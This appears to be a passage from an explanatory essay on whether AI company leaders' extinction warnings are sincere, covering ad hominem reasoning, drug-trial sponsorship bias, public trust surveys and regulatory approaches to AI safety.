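A committee of the House of Lords warned that fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The paper adds that people in poorer countries may have the most to lose if rich countries decide which danger comes first. But a legislature can address both catastrophic risks and immediate problems. In autumn 2025, California passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risks, and another law to protect people, especially children, who use AI chatbots as companions. To show that one kind of law displaces the other, researchers would have to compare legislatures'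 agendas or research budgets before and after the warnings became prominent.

The lobbying record also counts against the idea that companies use extinction to escape rules on present harms. When companies wanted Congress to suspend state AI laws for ten years, which would have blocked many rules on discrimination and fraud, they talked about innovation and competition with China rather than extinction. The House passed the suspension.

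If the danger is real, talking about it isn't a distraction, even if it takes time from something else. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Few people would complain that fire drills distract a school from teaching, though they would if the drills took up half the week. Neither side has said how much attention the risk of human extinction from AI deserves.

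### Warning and racing

The harder charge to answer is that AI leaders don't act as if they believe their own warnings. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh argues that leaders who keep warning of danger must eventually change how their companies behave. She observes that an employee who fears the technology can leave or stay and argue, while a chief executive can also slow down.

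Musk is the clearest example of someone who warned about AI while racing to build it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause work for at least six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. He had registered xAI in Nevada that same month, and it released its first chatbot in November. Whatever he believed about the danger, a pause would have slowed his competitors much more than him and helped his new company catch up.

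Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing models after their leaders asked for a slowdown in September 2026. By mid-November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. All three were among the most capable models in the world.

The companies respond that they asked for everyone to slow down, and that if one company slowed alone, a less careful one would only take the lead. Umoh notes that the limits Amodei proposes depend on coordination across the industry, and that Altman has suggested the leading companies are discussing collective action. Amodei's plan also never called for a halt to training or releases, so the new models don't break any promise.

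It is not necessarily hypocritical to build something while asking for limits on it. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles while they negotiated the arms-control treaties of the 1970s, and neither would have trusted a rival that demanded it disarm first. People can sincerely want an agreement and still refuse to stop building until they have one. But governments that were happy with an arms race could also talk about treaties for years, so this argument explains why a sincere leader might race without showing that any particular leader is sincere.

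It also assumes that a company that slows down alone must lose its lead, which isn't quite true. A company three months ahead of its nearest competitor could delay its next model by six weeks and still be six weeks ahead. The delay would reduce its profits, but a careless rival wouldn't overtake it. Anthropic's promised delay of at least six weeks and OpenAI's September pause in training are real departures from a flat-out race, but they are small compared with the danger the leaders describe. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% would normally accept more than six weeks' lost sales to reduce that risk, if the delay would reduce it at all.

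The weak point in the leaders' position is that they decide for themselves whether the world is safer with their companies near the front. Each says it is, and each has a financial interest worth billions of dollars in thinking so. Coxon worked for two of those companies and concluded that he could do more good by leaving. Hubinger and Nanda share much of his fear but have stayed.

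## When does a speaker's motive matter?

A leader who could make billions of dollars from his company being near the front of the AGI race may still be right that the world is safer with it there. Critics sometimes conclude that a claim is false because the speaker profits if people believe it, a mistake philosophers call the circumstantial ad hominem or the genetic fallacy.

The textbook publisher McGraw Hill defines the genetic fallacy for students as rejecting a claim because of its origin or history. *Fallacies of Irrelevant and Inadequate Support* gives the example of dismissing chemistry because it grew out of alchemy. The alchemists started from bad assumptions, but chemists now have their own evidence. Similarly, the odd beliefs of some early AGI enthusiasts aren't evidence about whether anyone can build it.

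According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, someone commits the circumstantial ad hominem (Latin for "to the person") by alleging that self-interest rather than good evidence supports a person's position. Its example is a study by factory owners which finds that their pollution is within the legal limit. The study could be sound even if people reject it as self-serving. A related mistake is to ignore a neighbour's advice to exercise because she doesn't exercise herself. Amodei's warnings about AI could likewise be correct even though he builds it.

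The philosopher David Hitchcock doubts that people really make these mistakes. In *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* he describes a 2005 talk on climate change in which the speaker claimed on a slide that people with much to lose were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock suggested afterwards that the speaker meant this as a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully, and the speaker agreed. Hitchcock thinks a charge of bias is a good reason for closer scrutiny, but not proof that someone is wrong.

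Serazio uses the charge in this modest way when he says that a warning about AI can be both true and an advertisement. But Hitchcock is a little too generous to people who make such charges, because listeners who learn that a speaker profits often stop listening instead of scrutinising what the speaker says.

### Three statements by a company head

Hitchcock, following the logicians Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair, lists three cases in which a speaker's character or interests are clearly relevant: when we rely on an expert's opinion, when we accept a statement on someone's word, and when a person wants a position of public trust. Three statements by the head of an invented AI company show how much the relevance of his motive depends on what he asks people to accept.

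Suppose an AI executive says, "Our model has proved this theorem, and here is the proof." Anyone with the right software can check the proof, so it doesn't matter whether he is greedy. But his motives might explain why he announced this success and kept quiet about a hundred failures. The proof shows that the model can prove such a theorem, but not how often it succeeds.

Next he says, "We tested the model for dangerous behaviour and it passed, but the tests are secret." He may have a good reason for secrecy, since published tests could help attackers. But people have only his word, and how much they can trust it depends on what he would have said if the model had failed.

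Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a model is safe, and that 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones pass the safety tests. A speaker then announces that the model passed. If he would say this only when it was true, your estimate should rise to about 97%. If he would say it whatever the result, your estimate should stay at 80%, because you would have heard the same announcement either way. If you think he is equally likely to be either sort of speaker, it should rise to about 88%.

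So distrust can justify ignoring his statement, but not treating it as evidence that the model is dangerous. His refusal to show anyone the tests might be such evidence, if a company with good results would normally let an outside evaluator see them. He could also mislead people without lying by running twenty tests and describing only the fifteen that the model passed.

Finally he says, "Trust us to decide when a model is too dangerous to release." Nobody can check this, because he is asking for power over decisions he hasn't made yet. His motives matter a lot here, as a candidate's do in an election, but good motives wouldn't be enough. A sincere leader can make a bad mistake, change his mind or lose his job to someone less careful.

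Real companies make requests of all these kinds. Anthropic asked people to take something on trust when it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR had seen that evidence. Amodei's call for a government agency that could block his models is close to the opposite of the third statement. But by holding 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote, the co-founders are asking the public and the shareholders to trust their judgement.

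### What happens when drug companies test their own drugs

Medicine offers the best measurements of how far a financial interest can distort evidence, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products and other bodies pay for similar ones. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared the two kinds of trial. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

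The table gives the main results as risk ratios. A ratio above 1 means that something was more common in studies with industry money than in studies without it, and a ratio of 1 means that it was equally common in both.

| What the papers compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favourable to the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Results favourable to the product on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
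| Overall conclusions favourable to the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Agreement between a study's results and its conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, the first ratio implies that 63 or 64 out of 100 industry studies would. The result on harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show a difference. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

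The industry studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias came from something those checks don't detect. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for open medical research, lists some possible sources they described, including how sponsors frame the question and which results they report. For example, a company might compare its drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the best existing treatment. An AI company could similarly run excellent tests, but only for the dangers its model handles well.

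The same numbers are also a reason to avoid cynicism. Even if bias explains the whole difference, about 50 of the 64 favourable industry results would have been favourable anyway. Someone who threw out all 64 would lose nearly four such results for each one that depended on the sponsor. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies may choose to test the drugs most likely to work.

Openness about methods hasn't solved the problem. Joel Lexchin, one of the review's authors, told CMAJ when an earlier version came out that a decade of reforms, including public trial registers and the disclosure of raw data, "haven't made any difference". *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at more recent trials and found that the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 that industry paid for alone and 80% of the 106 where it shared the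 cost. The most-cited trials are a poor sample, because researchers tend to cite successes, but the gap suggests that having another funder may help.

Nobody can calculate a similar ratio for AI companies. There are thousands of comparable drug trials but only a handful of frontier developers, and outsiders usually study their most powerful models on the developers' terms. It is also much harder to tell which result an AI company wants than which a drug company wants, because a finding that a model is dangerous could frighten off customers, or it could impress investors and support a rule the company favours. The distortion in AI could therefore be larger or smaller than in medicine, and could go in either direction.

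The drug studies show that money can shift results without fraud or sloppy work. They compared sources of funding and didn't examine researchers' motives, so they support the structural claim about incentives more than any claim about greedy individuals.

### The accusers have interests too

The philosopher Susan Stebbing warned that people tend to look out for fallacies only when someone else is arguing with them (quoted in University of Minnesota Libraries' *Evaluating Arguments*). Critics of AI companies should therefore expect the same questions about their own motives.

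"Reverse regulatory capture" is when an industry complains of capture to block a rule. The complaint is useful because it appeals to people who distrust big business, including many who would normally want more regulation. A company that says "this rule would cost us money" gets little sympathy, but may get a lot if it says the rule favors its largest competitor.

Several of those who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture would gain if the rules failed. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that might have to comply with them, and he has spent heavily on elections to keep regulation light. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would need fewer if they slowed down. Developers who release open models would probably face the strictest tests before release. Start-ups that build on free models could lose access to those models even if a law exempted the start-ups themselves.

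Writers and campaigners have interests too. Hao, Becker, and Hanna and Bender have books to sell, newsletter writers need subscribers, and nonprofits need donors. The sums are tiny beside Brockman's $30 billion, but they may matter more to the people who receive them. Reputation also matters, since someone who has argued for years that AGI is a con would find it embarrassing to change her mind. The companies' defenders have interests as well, as Alexander's part in writing *AI 2027* shows.

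None of this makes the accusers wrong. When Andreessen says a licensing rule would protect large companies, anyone can check by reading the rule and working out who would pay. Hao's accounts of private conversations at OpenAI depend more on her care and her sources' honesty, so it counts in her favour that she published a correction when Masley challenged her figures on water. An investor who wants no new rules is in effect making the third statement on the companies' behalf, because without rules the companies decide for themselves what is safe.

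One way to test a complaint about capture is to change the rule and see whether the complaint goes away. California's bill SB 1047 spared nearly all start-ups, but Andreessen's firm still opposed it. The firm could fairly say that start-ups depend on large open models, which the bill covered. That is a serious objection, but it concerns the burden of safety rules on open models and has little to do with capture.

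Hitchcock gives an example of where such quarrels lead. In 2006 an executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a newspaper attacking the character of Brigitte Bardot, the French actress, who was campaigning against the seal hunt. A reader replied sarcastically that the executive would surely never defend the hunt just to protect profits. Hitchcock thinks both had a legitimate point. But anyone who wanted to know whether Canada should end the hunt would have learned little from either letter, and much of the exchange between Huang and Amodei is unhelpful in the same way.

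### How far the public trusts the companies

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that survey answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. For example, many people choose a middle answer if one is offered. But across American surveys with quite different questions, few people say they trust AI companies.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Only 8% answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit", while 59% answered "not too much" or "none". Even more, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Confidence in companies had barely changed since August 2024, but the share who doubted the government had risen by five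 percentage points. The public's lower trust in officials is a problem for people who want them to take decisions away from the companies.

Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) came closer to asking about motives. It asked adults whether AI development "is being led by people or organizations that represent your interests". The share who said no rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026. The share who said yes stayed at 5%, while the share who felt they didn't know enough fell from 54% to 46%, so most of the new distrust probably came from people who previously had no opinion. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

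The largest of these surveys needs the same scrutiny as a drug company's trial. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The result is unflattering to the AI industry, but it suits Anthropic, which was campaigning for independent testing. The Pew and Quinnipiac surveys make the result easier to believe, since both found widespread distrust and neither organisation sells AI.

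Widespread distrust isn't evidence that the leaders are dishonest, because most of the people who answered have no special knowledge of them. The distrust matters more when a leader asks for discretion over important decisions. Nobody elected the heads of these companies, so the public's distrust is a serious difficulty if they want to be trusted with those decisions.

### Rules for sincere and insincere leaders

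Since outsiders may never know what Altman or Amodei wants, it makes sense to prefer rules that work whatever their motives. Legal liability is one example, because it gives even a greedy leader a reason to be careful. In Anthropic's survey, 47% of people put liability among the three best ways to make sure AI serves humanity, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Putting safety ahead of growth, which 44% chose, depends on the leaders' goodwill unless somebody can enforce it.

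Rules about evidence can work in a similar way. A company could have to register its safety tests with an outside body before running them, then report every result, including the failures. This would be a small burden for an honest company and would make it harder for a dishonest one to hide bad news. But Lexchin's experience with drug trials suggests that registration alone would achieve little, so someone outside the company should probably choose and run some of the tests. The evaluators would also need to be independent, and Karpf worries that those now working inside the companies are not.

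Critics who agree that companies capture regulators draw opposite conclusions about what to do. Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* for passing very few new laws about technology. He says companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape any rules meant to restrain them, and legislators can't know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good ones. He would rely mainly on the general law of negligence, contract and fraud, which applies to everyone and which judges can adapt case by case. The AI Now Institute shares his fear of corporate power but wants to change the structure of the industry. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want government evaluators inside the companies.

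Under each of these plans, people would have to trust judges, competition authorities or government testers instead of the companies, and the companies can try to influence all of them. Dickinson has a point that it is harder to lobby for a change in long-established general law than for an exemption in a new bill. But he includes the elevator among the inventions that frightened people into making laws, and governments still inspect elevators. Few passengers would want the inspections to end. Like Khan's call to enforce existing laws, his approach suits fraud or defamation better than a catastrophe. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is will still disagree about the rules, even if they agree about the leaders' motives.
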